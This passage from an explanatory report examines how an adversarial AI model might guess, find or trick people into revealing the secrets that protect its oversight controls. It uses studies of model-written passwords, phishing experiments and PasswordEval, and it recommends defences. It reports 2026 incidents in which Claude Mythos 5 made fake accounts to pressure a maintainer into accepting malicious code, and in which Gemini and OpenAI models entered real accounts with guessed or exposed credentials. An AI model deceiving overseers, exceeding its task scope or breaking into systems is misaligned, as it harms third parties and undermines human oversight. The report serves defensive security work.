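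Ordinary strength meters did not detect any of this. They check for dictionary words, common formats and uneven use of characters, and several of them rated one of Claude's passwords at around 100 bits. Manthorpe (2026), in *Are you using an AI-generated password?*, checked the research for Sky News and found a meter that estimated a Claude password would take 129 million trillion years to crack. That estimate might be reasonable if a secure generator had produced the password. But a meter checks only the finished string, and the same string can be strong or weak depending on how it was generated.

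### Why a higher temperature didn't help

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Irregular's main test used 0.7, a common value. At 1.0, the highest Claude allows, two of ten more requests still returned the model's most frequent password. At 0, all ten requests returned it.

Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, but slowly. If a model gives one character a 99% chance and another 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the first only to about 91%. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature of freely available models as high as 10. The choices became somewhat more even but still failed the statistical tests for randomness, and the models increasingly failed to answer in the required format.

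### Passwords that nobody asked for

Coding agents can run programs on the user's computer, so they could call a secure password generator with a single command. Irregular found that they did so only some of the time. Claude Code usually wrote the password itself when it ran on Opus 4.5 and usually called a generator when it ran on Opus 4.6, but slightly rewording the request was enough to reverse this. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, sometimes called a generator, but in several other attempts it wrote the password itself and described it in its reasoning as strong and random.

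The agents also wrote passwords themselves when the user hadn't mentioned one. Irregular found model-written passwords in database configuration files. In another case, an agent wrote a default access key into the code of a program that reports a computer system's performance. The key was a machine credential, but no secure generator had produced it, and a user who didn't read the code wouldn't know that.

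GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials in public code, tried to find out how common this is. It first collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but their passwords still followed patterns. One version of Llama put the same six characters into 96% of its passwords.

GitGuardian then built statistical profiles of these habits and compared them with 34 million passwords that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed about 28,000 as model-generated, fewer than one in a thousand, and concluded that the problem is not widespread. The count is rough, because a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would alone produce 34,000 matches. It also leaves out private code, where a company would normally keep the configuration of its oversight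 tools. But some of the passwords were in changes that an AI agent had signed as co-author, so agents do sometimes write passwords into real projects.

### Newer models

The difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggests that developers can train agents to call a generator more often. The frontier models of late 2026 may do so even more reliably, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of Irregular's test with them. Passwords that older agents wrote will stay in use until somebody replaces them.

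In mid-2026, language models were still bad at producing randomness without a tool. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 problems that each required drawing random values from a known distribution. A model passed a problem if 100 of its answers could plausibly have come from that distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. Better general ability evidently doesn't bring better randomness, since GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under 5%, while a much smaller Qwen model passed nearly 18%. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by telling them to choose at random between equivalent options, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most predictable there too.

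A model that calls a tool for random numbers can still get predictable ones. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, the models used a standard random-number function, but the test environment seemed to start it from the same value each time, so it kept giving the same results. Telling the models to take the starting value from the clock worked when they followed the instruction, which the older Gemini 2.5 didn't always do. Starting from the clock is good enough for a simulation but not for a secret, because if a program uses the time in whole seconds, anyone who knows the day it ran has only 86,400 possible results to try.

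### Could one model guess another's password?

Irregular and GitGuardian measured how predictable the passwords were. Neither tested whether one model could guess a secret that another had produced in real use, and there seems to be no published test of this.

Guessing a password could be much harder than the 36% suggests. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords began with a capital letter in Irregular's test, but all began with a lowercase letter in GitGuardian's, so the passwords it generates most often apparently depend on details of the set-up. A real task also involves project names, password rules and pages of surrounding code, any of which might change the password. The guesser would also need to know which model generated the password, and GitGuardian's profiles identified the right model only 55% of the time.

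An adversarial model could be the same model as the agent that set up the oversight software, which might give it an advantage that no human acquaintance has. It would then share that agent's habits in choosing passwords, and it might be able to read the original request in the project's history. GitGuardian warns that a password an agent writes may end up in the agent's log file, where it is exposed however random it is, so the adversarial model might not have to guess.

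### Language models as gatekeepers

Operators may also use a model to check secrets, for example by telling an assistant to release certain information only to people who give a code phrase. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called PasswordEval. It has 500 invented scenarios, each with a password and a piece of confidential information. The model's instructions contain both, along with a rule to release the information only to a user who gives the password. Each scenario includes one request with the right password and another with a wrong password or none.

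| Model | Correctly refused without the password | Correctly released the information with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 63.4% | 95.0% |

The commercial models almost never gave access to someone without the right password, but they refused 5% to 18% of the people who gave it. The first column means little without the second, because a model that refused everyone would score 100% in the first. The smallest Qwen model revealed the password itself in 36% of the requests that lacked it.

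Sam and colleagues required models to repeat the confidential text word for word and counted correct paraphrases as failures, so the true rate of wrongful refusals may be somewhat lower than the measured rate. However, they also made the task easier by showing the models an example of each correct response.

The models did worse when the requests used known manipulative wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash had refused every ordinary request without the password, but it refused only 40.4% of the manipulative ones. GPT-4o still refused everyone without the password, but it now released the information to only 37.8% of those who had it. For an oversight control, refusing someone who has the password can be as serious as letting in an impostor, because that person might be an operator trying to stop a system in an emergency.

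Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. It slightly improved how often Qwen-3 14B released the information correctly, but it made Qwen-3 8B reveal the password more often. In a harder version of the test, users had to provide as many as ten passwords in the right order, and accuracy generally fell as the number of passwords grew.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score much better. A language model is still less reliable at checking passwords than an ordinary login program, which compares what the user typed with what it has stored and gives the same answer however the user asks. A model that starts each conversation afresh also needs other software to count failed attempts from earlier conversations.

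The model must also have access to the secret to check it. A login system can check a password against a stored hash, but in PasswordEval the password itself was in the model's instructions. Sam and colleagues found that it often appeared in the written reasoning even when the final answer did not reveal it. If an operator saves that reasoning in a log, anyone who can read the log can get the password.

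## How people are tricked into giving up secrets

An attacker is unlikely to guess a passphrase of six random words, but could still trick an administrator into revealing it. A phishing message might lead her to a fake login page. In voice impersonation, a caller pretends to be a colleague or relative, sometimes using a computer-generated copy of that person's voice. In help-desk deception, the impostor calls the support staff and asks them to reset her login.

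The risk depends on how often such deception works and whether a language model is better at it than people who do it for a living.

### Clicks on AI-written emails

*Spear phishing* is phishing aimed at a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do this without human help. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. For two groups, an AI tool looked up each person on the web and wrote an email tailored to them. In one of those groups, the researchers could correct the tool's work before the email went out.

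Of the people who received the tool's own emails, 54% clicked a link, compared with 56% for the corrected emails and 54% for an email written by human experts. In the control group, which received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked.

These rates are rough because each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 70%. The participants had also signed up for what they believed were targeted marketing emails, so a message about their own field was roughly what they expected. On the other hand, 41 of them showed no activity after signing up, and some of those may never have read the email.

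Also, people who clicked the link might not have given up their passwords. The link led to a survey, and the study didn't measure how many of them would have entered their login details.

The AI tool found accurate and useful information on 88% of the participants, an early sign of how well models can profile people. Each email cost about four cents, while the researchers needed about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand. The savings would matter a lot to a criminal with thousands of targets, but hardly at all to an adversarial model that wanted to deceive a dozen particular people.

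*SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry figure that real phishing operations get click rates of up to 54% with AI and roughly 12% without. These rates match those of the 2024 experiment so closely that the figure probably comes from that experiment and does not independently confirm it.

A later experiment got much lower rates. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link, so about one email in 22 worked. The emails came from general templates instead of research into each person, so the lower rates don't show that people had become harder to fool since 2024. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have put them on their guard. The study had no comparison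 group that received human-written emails, and it also counted only clicks.

Two studies asked people for their opinions of phishing emails instead of trying to trick them. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) recruited working people and had a language model write emails based on their roles and workplaces. The participants rated how convincing the emails were and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared how suspicious people found AI-written emails and real phishing emails. It measured perceptions because testing such emails on the people they target raises serious ethical concerns.

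People who have agreed to judge an email probably read it more carefully than people going through their inbox. The newer studies therefore can't replace the click rates from 2024, even though those came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model far behind the current frontier.

### A test on 9,129 university employees

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the most useful experiment here, which was larger and recorded what people did after they clicked. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three phishing emails from the same instructions. The security team at a large university then sent one email to each of 9,129 employees, including student workers. The emails bypassed the university's filters and seemed to come from inside the university.

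| Apparent sender | Writer | Clicked the link | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor | Professional | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| The recipient's supervisor | GPT-4 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| The university, about an event | Professional | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| The university, about an event | GPT-4 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| An unfamiliar colleague | Professional | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| An unfamiliar colleague | GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
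| All emails | Professional | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| All emails | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 did clearly better than the professional only with the email about an event. The researchers had edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in subject, personal detail and urgency, which may have hidden some of the difference between them.

Who the email appeared to come from mattered far more than who wrote it. About 11% of people entered data when it seemed to come from their supervisor, compared with about 1% when it seemed to be from a colleague they didn't know. The emails also had different subjects, so the sender may not explain the whole gap. But a tenfold difference is hard to explain by the subject alone, and it suggests that a model's position in an organisation could matter more than how well it writes.

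Overall, 44% of those who clicked entered something. The share was about half for the supervisor's email and under a quarter for the unfamiliar colleague's, so we can't use a fixed rate to estimate passwords from the clicks in other studies. Even the data-entry figures may overstate the number of passwords, because the paper counts other information as well as login details.

One email to one person therefore had roughly a 5% chance of getting data. That is far higher than the chance of guessing a random six-word passphrase. The chances are closer for a human-chosen password, since KNNGuess guessed about 10% of security-savvy users' passwords when given an old one.

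As with guessing, the risk grows with the size of the team. If each of twenty overseers independently has a 5% chance of giving up a password, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. At the 11% rate for the supervisor's email, it is about 90%. But each extra recipient is also someone who might notice the deception and report it.

### Training, warnings and reports

Many employers try to lower these rates with *embedded training*. They send staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who falls for one immediately gets a lesson. The university in the study by Bethany and colleagues ran such exercises every month, required security training every year and sent out a weekly warning about a current scam. About 5% of its employees still entered data. The study had no untrained group, so we don't know how many would have done so without these measures.

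More direct evidence comes from a company trial that, according to Bethany and colleagues, lasted 15 months and included more than 14,000 people. The resulting paper, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), concludes that embedded training, as employers commonly use it, is not effective and can have negative side effects. A later company study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that the training could cause misunderstandings and make employees overconfident, which may explain the earlier result.

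This is evidence against relying on lessons given to people who fail a phishing test to protect an oversight account, but not against teaching people about phishing in general.

The university's technical staff did about as well as everyone else. Among 201 employees in IT and information security, 13.4% clicked and 5.0% entered data. The second figure represents only ten people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. People who supervised others weren't very different either, with 4.3% entering data. They were more careful than average with the email that seemed to come from their own supervisor, but less careful with the one about an event.

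In the company trial, warnings on suspicious emails worked better than training. So did having employees report suspicious messages, which the researchers found effective and practical, with little work for the security staff. Reporting is of limited use for AI oversight, though, because it protects people who haven't yet opened a message that others have received, and an adversarial model might write to only one person.

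### The help desk at Clorox

Even a careful overseer depends on other people to protect her account. Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, had used the services company Cognizant for help-desk support since 2013. In August 2023, a cyberattack severely disrupted Clorox's operations. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025, alleging that the help desk had repeatedly given login details to an impostor.

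The lawsuit includes partial transcripts of three calls. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), they allegedly show the caller asking for password resets and the support staff agreeing without checking who was calling. Clorox says the staff ignored the clear reset procedures it had given Cognizant.

These are Clorox's claims, although the transcripts make them quite specific. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed. The Record reports that Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, and CPO Magazine attributes $49 million of that to direct remediation.

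TechInformed adds that the help desk allegedly reset the employee's second proof of identity along with the password. If so, the second proof gave no protection, because the same help desk could reset both. Even phishing-resistant authentication, which leaves the user no secret to type or tell, would fail the same way if a help desk registered a new device for anyone who asked.

Insurance Journal says the staff could have asked, for example, for the caller's employee number or the name of the caller's manager. Either check might have stopped an outsider. But a model that can read a company's email and staff directory may well know both answers, so these checks have the same weakness as recovery questions. A help desk that protects access to AI oversight needs proof of identity that the AI system can't look up.

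### Claude Mythos 5 and a software maintainer

In the phishing experiments, people decided whom to deceive and told the models to write the messages. In July 2026, a model tried to deceive someone without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models.

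AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The public doesn't get the models in this form. The exercise ran on virtual machines isolated from the rest of AISI's systems, and no model tried to break out of them.

During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The model made fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's *maintainer*, the person who decides which changes to accept, to approve its code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and by October, after further investigation, AISI (2026) stated that the incident had caused none.

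AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. It tried to deceive people far less often, since most of the 17 actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. Nobody had told it to stay away from real people, because AISI had not thought that necessary for models with safety training. But it had no instruction to deceive anyone, and in some runs it exceeded the scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

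The model tried to get the maintainer's approval rather than a password. The maintainer was in much the same position as a manager who has to approve an AI system's actions. If a model can talk the manager into approving an action, it doesn't need the manager's login, so making the login more secure won't help.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often such pressure would succeed. AISI says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

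### What the model said when asked

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

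The more information the researchers added, the more often Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The explicit instruction helped a lot, and an operator would normally put it somewhere more prominent than the model's own notes. Still, 3 in 25 is a high failure rate for such a plain instruction.

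Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly in part because it more often suspected it was being tested. The simulation may have affected the other models' behaviour too, and the researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation so often.

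An operator therefore can't learn much by asking a model whether it would deceive its overseers. The model may give the right answer in conversation and behave differently halfway through a long, difficult task. Reading its reasoning may not be enough either, because in the replays where models attacked, they explicitly considered the possibility of real harm in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

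### From strangers to operators

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model can persuade its own operators to give up a secret. The phishing studies used emails from strangers or supposed colleagues, and the people who fell for them at worst had to take a training course.

Operators should be warier than this, especially if they know their controls assume an adversarial model. They may also have a record of everything the model writes. While a wrong password looks like a typing mistake, a message that tries to trick an overseer is evidence of deception and a good reason to shut the model down. A criminal can usually send a million more emails after a failure, but a model that understood this risk might make far fewer attempts.

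Familiarity makes people more likely to trust a message. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 employees who had entered data, and 34 replied. They rated how much different features had influenced their decision to trust the message, on a scale from 1 to 5. The internal email address averaged 4.77 and the message's urgency 3.43. With so few replies, these averages are imprecise. But several respondents had checked the sender or looked for spelling mistakes and gone ahead anyway, so they were wary of outsiders without suspecting an insider.

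An AI system that people use every day is an insider in this sense. Its messages come from the right address, concern real, ongoing work, and have usually been helpful. People in the experiments each received between one and three emails, whereas an assistant may exchange thousands of messages with the same engineer over a year. We can't tell from these results whether the engineer would get better at noticing an odd request or just stop checking.

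She might also hand over a password when nobody is deceiving her. If the assistant reports that it can't open a database, pasting the password into the chat may be the quickest way to get the work done.

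## Incidents in which AI models used guessed or exposed credentials

In 2026, several AI models got into real accounts with credentials that nobody had given them. Google's Gemini guessed at least one of these credentials. This is the closest publicly known case to an AI model guessing a secret that protects its oversight, although the password had nothing to do with overseeing an AI system.

### The Gemini test

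Irregular, the company that studied the passwords language models write, also tests new models for AI developers. In May 2026 it gave Gemini a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a particular piece of information. The target was software belonging to a fictional company that, Sabin reports, had the same name as a real one.

Gemini should not have been able to reach the real company, but the test environment had internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the access was unintentional and acknowledges that it led some models to take offensive action in the real world. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the access to a mistake in configuring the isolation controls, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The developers may be partly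 to blame, since an unnamed source told Sabin that they and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests.

Google didn't learn that its model had guessed its way into a real company until about two months later, in late July, when Irregular told the affected developers. Google then made sure that the three companies knew. It said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it, and confirmed the incidents on September 18.

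*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. Google was the last of the four to disclose this.

The damage seems to have been slight. Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google hasn't named the companies or the version of Gemini, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), so outsiders can't check much of Google's account.

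### One guessed password or three

Reports differ on how much guessing Gemini did. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told the news agency AFP that the model "found public information online and guessed credentials" to get into the websites, and that it had stopped in all three instances. The AFP story, carried by New Vision as *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026), gives the impression that Gemini got into all three companies by guessing.

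The Wall Street Journal's account, which Sabin and TechSpot both repeat, is more specific. At one company, Gemini tried passwords until one worked. In the other two cases, it used credentials it found in public code repositories.

These accounts can be reconciled. Adkins was describing three cases in one sentence, and the "public information" may have been the exposed credentials. Google might also count trying a password found elsewhere as guessing. The three cases therefore most likely involved one guessed password and two sets of found credentials. However, Sabin and TechSpot rely on the same newspaper report, so their agreement doesn't make this split more certain. All the accounts are consistent with at least one guess.

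The password that Gemini guessed was almost certainly predictable. There are about 218 trillion possible passwords of eight random letters and digits, so trying them all would have taken nearly 7,000 years even if the website had accepted a thousand attempts per second. Somebody had probably chosen a simple password or never changed the software's default. Adkins hinted at something like this, without saying so outright, when she said that her team reports problems it finds in other people's systems, "even if it's as simple as a weak password" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites*, 2026).

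Criminals have used simple programs to try common passwords for decades, so guessing a password like that doesn't take a frontier model. Gemini, however, found the login page and decided to try guessing without a person directing each step.

### No sign that Gemini used personal knowledge

No published account of the incident says that Gemini had any information about the person who chose the password. The phrase "public information" could mean an employee's biography or social media posts, but it could just as easily mean the company's name or a product manual that lists a default password.

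If Gemini used only the company's name, it had about as much information as the Interior Department's inspectors, but it had to get past a live website, while they could guess offline.

Gemini was also an outsider that had not spent months reading the email and chat of the company's staff, so the incident does not show whether such reading would help a model guess. It does confirm, outside a laboratory dataset, that some working logins can be guessed without it.

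### Mistaken identity or misalignment

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Google told the Wall Street Journal that the Gemini incident was not misalignment, and called the incident a case of "mistaken identity". Adkins said the model had acted appropriately because it stopped once it detected that it had broken into a real company.

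Gemini may plausibly have mistaken the real company for part of the exercise. Irregular had told it to break into a company that shared its name with a real one. Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that its own models were told they were in a simulation when they had live internet access. If Gemini had similar instructions, a real login page would have looked like part of the exercise. Constantin calls this a failure of the test environment, since a model that behaves aggressively in what it believes is an exercise is doing what the exercise requires.

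Jack Cable, who runs the AI security firm Corridor, told the Wall Street Journal that "models are going outside the bounds of what they should be doing" and carrying out actual cyberattacks. According to Bot Mutiny, The Verge pointed out that Adkins had not explained why breaking out of a test and attacking outsiders didn't count as misalignment.

Google's explanation also fits one of the three companies better than the other two. A shared name could easily explain how Gemini reached the first, but it is less clear why it treated the other two as part of the exercise. The reason may be another mix-up over names. The Israeli technology site CTech describes a model in Irregular's tests that strayed to a different website with a somewhat similar name. But Google has not published a transcript that would settle the matter, and its account is also the only evidence of when and why Gemini stopped.

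According to Google, Gemini stopped when it recognised its mistake, but it had already guessed the password. Its judgement therefore limited what it did inside the system but did not keep it out. An adversarial model would have no reason to stop once it was inside.

The dispute is mostly about why Gemini guessed, which affects how often we should expect models to try. It matters little to whether a password would keep a model out, because a login page accepts a correct password whatever the reason for entering it. Confusion could itself be a risk to oversight. During a security exercise, a model might come across its operators' real console and treat it as part of the challenge, much as Claude Mythos 5 referred to real people as "personas" during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

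### OpenAI's models and exposed credentials

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. OpenAI later said that in a small number of cases the models had also found and used credentials already publicly exposed on other services. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* puts the total at four accounts on four services, two of which gave the models read-only access.

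The table puts these accounts beside the three companies in the Gemini test, assuming that the Wall Street Journal's version is right.

| What the model entered | How it got the credential | Would a long random secret have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|
| One company's system (Gemini) | Guessed it | Yes |
| Two companies' systems (Gemini) | Found it in public repositories | No |
| Four accounts on four services (OpenAI's models) | Found it publicly exposed | No |

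In six of the seven cases in the table, the model used credentials it had found, and in the other it guessed them. CTech also mentions a model that obtained publicly posted credentials, but this may be one of the seven, so it should not be counted as an eighth.

Nobody gave away a credential in any of these cases, which may be because the models were attacking computer systems and had few occasions to talk to the people who ran them. The most similar case is the one in which Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

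The six-to-one ratio comes from a small sample that mixes companies with accounts, but its direction makes sense. A found credential works on the first attempt, whereas a guesser may use up every attempt and get nothing. A model that can search thousands of files in a few minutes would do better to look for a password before trying to guess one. This is probably even more true inside an organisation, where people are less careful about what they paste into a document than on a public website.

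### Failed attempts and undisclosed cases

Nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate a success rate for these incidents like those in the guessing studies. Success within k guesses depends on how many accounts the model tried and how many guesses it made at each. The published reports are consistent with Gemini making 100 guesses at each of 50 login pages and getting into one, a success rate of 2%. They are also consistent with it trying a single page and getting in on the fifth guess, which would suggest a more capable model or a weaker password.

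News coverage makes this worse because it leaves out models that guess wrongly and give up. The studies of Bitcoin brain wallets had a similar limitation.

According to figures from Irregular reported by CTech, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, typically after hundreds of turns, meaning steps in which the model acts and sees the result. This rate doesn't measure how often a guess succeeds, because it counts runs that strayed onto real systems, and most of the other runs presumably never reached a real login page. At one in 10,000, a company that ran a million similar tasks would still have about 100 incidents. The rate should be much lower for ordinary office tasks, which don't ask the model to break into anything, but a short test would be unlikely to reveal behaviour that appears only after hundreds of turns.

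Disclosure has also been incomplete. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require a public announcement. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Irregular declined on August 7 to say whether the fault had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular had already told Google by then, but a count of the public cases would have omitted Google and the three companies for another six weeks.

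Organisations can't be relied on to notice when an AI model breaks into their systems. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during testing, and two of them had not noticed by then, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). The use of a found password is especially easy to miss because it looks like an ordinary login. Repeated wrong guesses are easier to detect, provided someone keeps and reads a log of failed attempts.

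The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI and Anthropic told Semafor that developers switch off a model's safeguards in such exercises to measure its raw capability. It is unclear whether Google did the same with Gemini. A model without safeguards that has been told to attack is far more likely to try a stranger's password than an assistant asked to tidy a spreadsheet. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often models in everyday use would do this.

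The disabled safeguards are a weaker objection if the aim is to plan for an adversarial model, because the question is then how well the model would guess. One predictable password at an unnamed company is very little evidence of that, and Gemini might have failed entirely to guess a password chosen by a careful engineer.

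## Designing controls that do not depend on a guessable secret

Nobody has measured how well a capable model can guess the secrets of people it knows, so it is safest to design controls that would hold even if it guessed very well. Cryptographers have long planned for their opponents in this way. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces the idea to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military codes. The second was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. This became *Kerckhoffs's principle*, which Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system". It holds that a system's security must depend only on its keys, and that designers should assume everything else is public.

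A model that works in an office may have read the design documents for the console that can shut it down, the list of people on call and the instructions for replacing a lost login. Giving the console an obscure address would therefore add very little protection.

A memorable password is a key, but it doesn't satisfy the principle because "everything else" includes clues to it, such as the team's project names and the chooser's habits. The key has to be independent of anything the model could have read, as a randomly generated secret is.

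Petitcolas also concludes from the rules that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Two of Kerckhoffs's other rules suit AI oversight less well. He wanted keys that people could remember without notes, which made sense when nobody had a device to store them. He also wanted a system that one person could operate alone, but some oversight actions are safer if they require two people.

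### NIST's rules for passwords

The simplest improvement is to create each password with a secure random generator and store it in a password manager. A language model shouldn't make up passwords, because the ones it writes are predictable. A random password prevents guessing, but its owner can still paste it into a chat or type it into a fake website.

If people do choose their own passwords, the standard reference is NIST's SP 800-63B-4, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). Its rules are written for US government systems, and other organisations are free to adopt them.

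| Rule | What it protects against | What a model that knows the chooser might still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 characters if the password is the only proof of identity, or 8 if it is one of two | Attacks that try every short password | A long password made of familiar names and dates |
| A blocklist of common, expected and leaked passwords | The guesses a stranger would try first | Personal patterns that are on no general list |
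| At most 100 consecutive failed attempts | Long guessing attacks on a live login page | A password it can guess within 100 attempts |
| No compulsory mix of character types and no regular changes | Predictable alterations, such as Password1! | An old password that is still in use |
| No security questions when choosing a password, and no hints that a stranger can see | Clues from the login page itself | Security questions that a help desk still asks |

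The blocklist has the most important gap. NIST tells services to compare the whole password with the list, not the words inside it, so a list that includes "Kestrel" would still allow "Kestrel-console-2024". NIST also sees little benefit in very long lists, because the limit on failed attempts already stops an attacker after 100 guesses. This makes sense if the attacker's first 100 guesses are much the same for everyone. But a model that had studied one engineer would try 100 guesses chosen for that engineer, and no general list could contain every engineer's likely choices.

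### Keys that stay in a device

*Phishing-resistant authentication* usually relies on a small security key or a chip in a laptop, which creates a pair of linked keys for each website. The private key stays in the device, and the website stores the public key. A login then takes four steps:

1. The website sends a random value that it has not used before.
2. The user touches the device and enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
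3. The device signs the random value with the private key for that website's address.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

A fake website has a different address, so the device has no matching key to use there. An attacker who records a signature can't reuse it, because the next login uses a new random value. The one-time codes that phones display are not phishing-resistant, since a fake website can send the real one whatever the user types.

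Temoshok and colleagues define three levels of assurance. A password alone is enough for the lowest. The middle level requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, and services must offer a phishing-resistant option. The highest level, AAL3, requires phishing resistance and a private key that cannot be copied out of its hardware, which excludes keys that sync between devices through the cloud. The user also needs a second proof, such as a PIN, and must take a deliberate action at each login, such as pressing a button. Users must log in again at least every 12 hours, and should have to do so after 15 minutes of inactivity.

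An oversight console should require AAL3, NIST's highest authentication assurance level. Users may choose their own PINs, but NIST allows at most ten consecutive wrong attempts before the authentication device stops working. Ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

Security keys make guessing largely irrelevant and leave no password in a document for a model to find, but they can't stop an overseer from logging in and following instructions in a deceptive message.

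People also lose their devices. Temoshok and colleagues treat a lost device as stolen and require the service to cancel or suspend it promptly. They reason that failing to cancel a compromised device usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. That may not be true if the device belongs to the only person on duty who can stop an AI system. Each overseer therefore needs a second key, already registered and stored elsewhere.

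Buying two security keys for each of twenty overseers would be a small expense for most companies that run AI systems. Inconvenience may be the bigger problem, because people look for ways around a tedious login. It makes sense to apply the strictest rules only to oversight accounts, which a few people use occasionally.

### The 2026 attacks on RSA

Many digital keys rely on mathematics that researchers have recently used AI to attack. In RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who works out the two primes can compute the private key. The private key is random, but the public key, which an attacker can see, contains enough information to determine it, so RSA is safe only as long as the calculation takes too long.

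In *RSA-896*, published on September 19, 2026, Weis (2026) gave the two prime factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Claude's help. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. The previous record, 862 bits, was 16 days old (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

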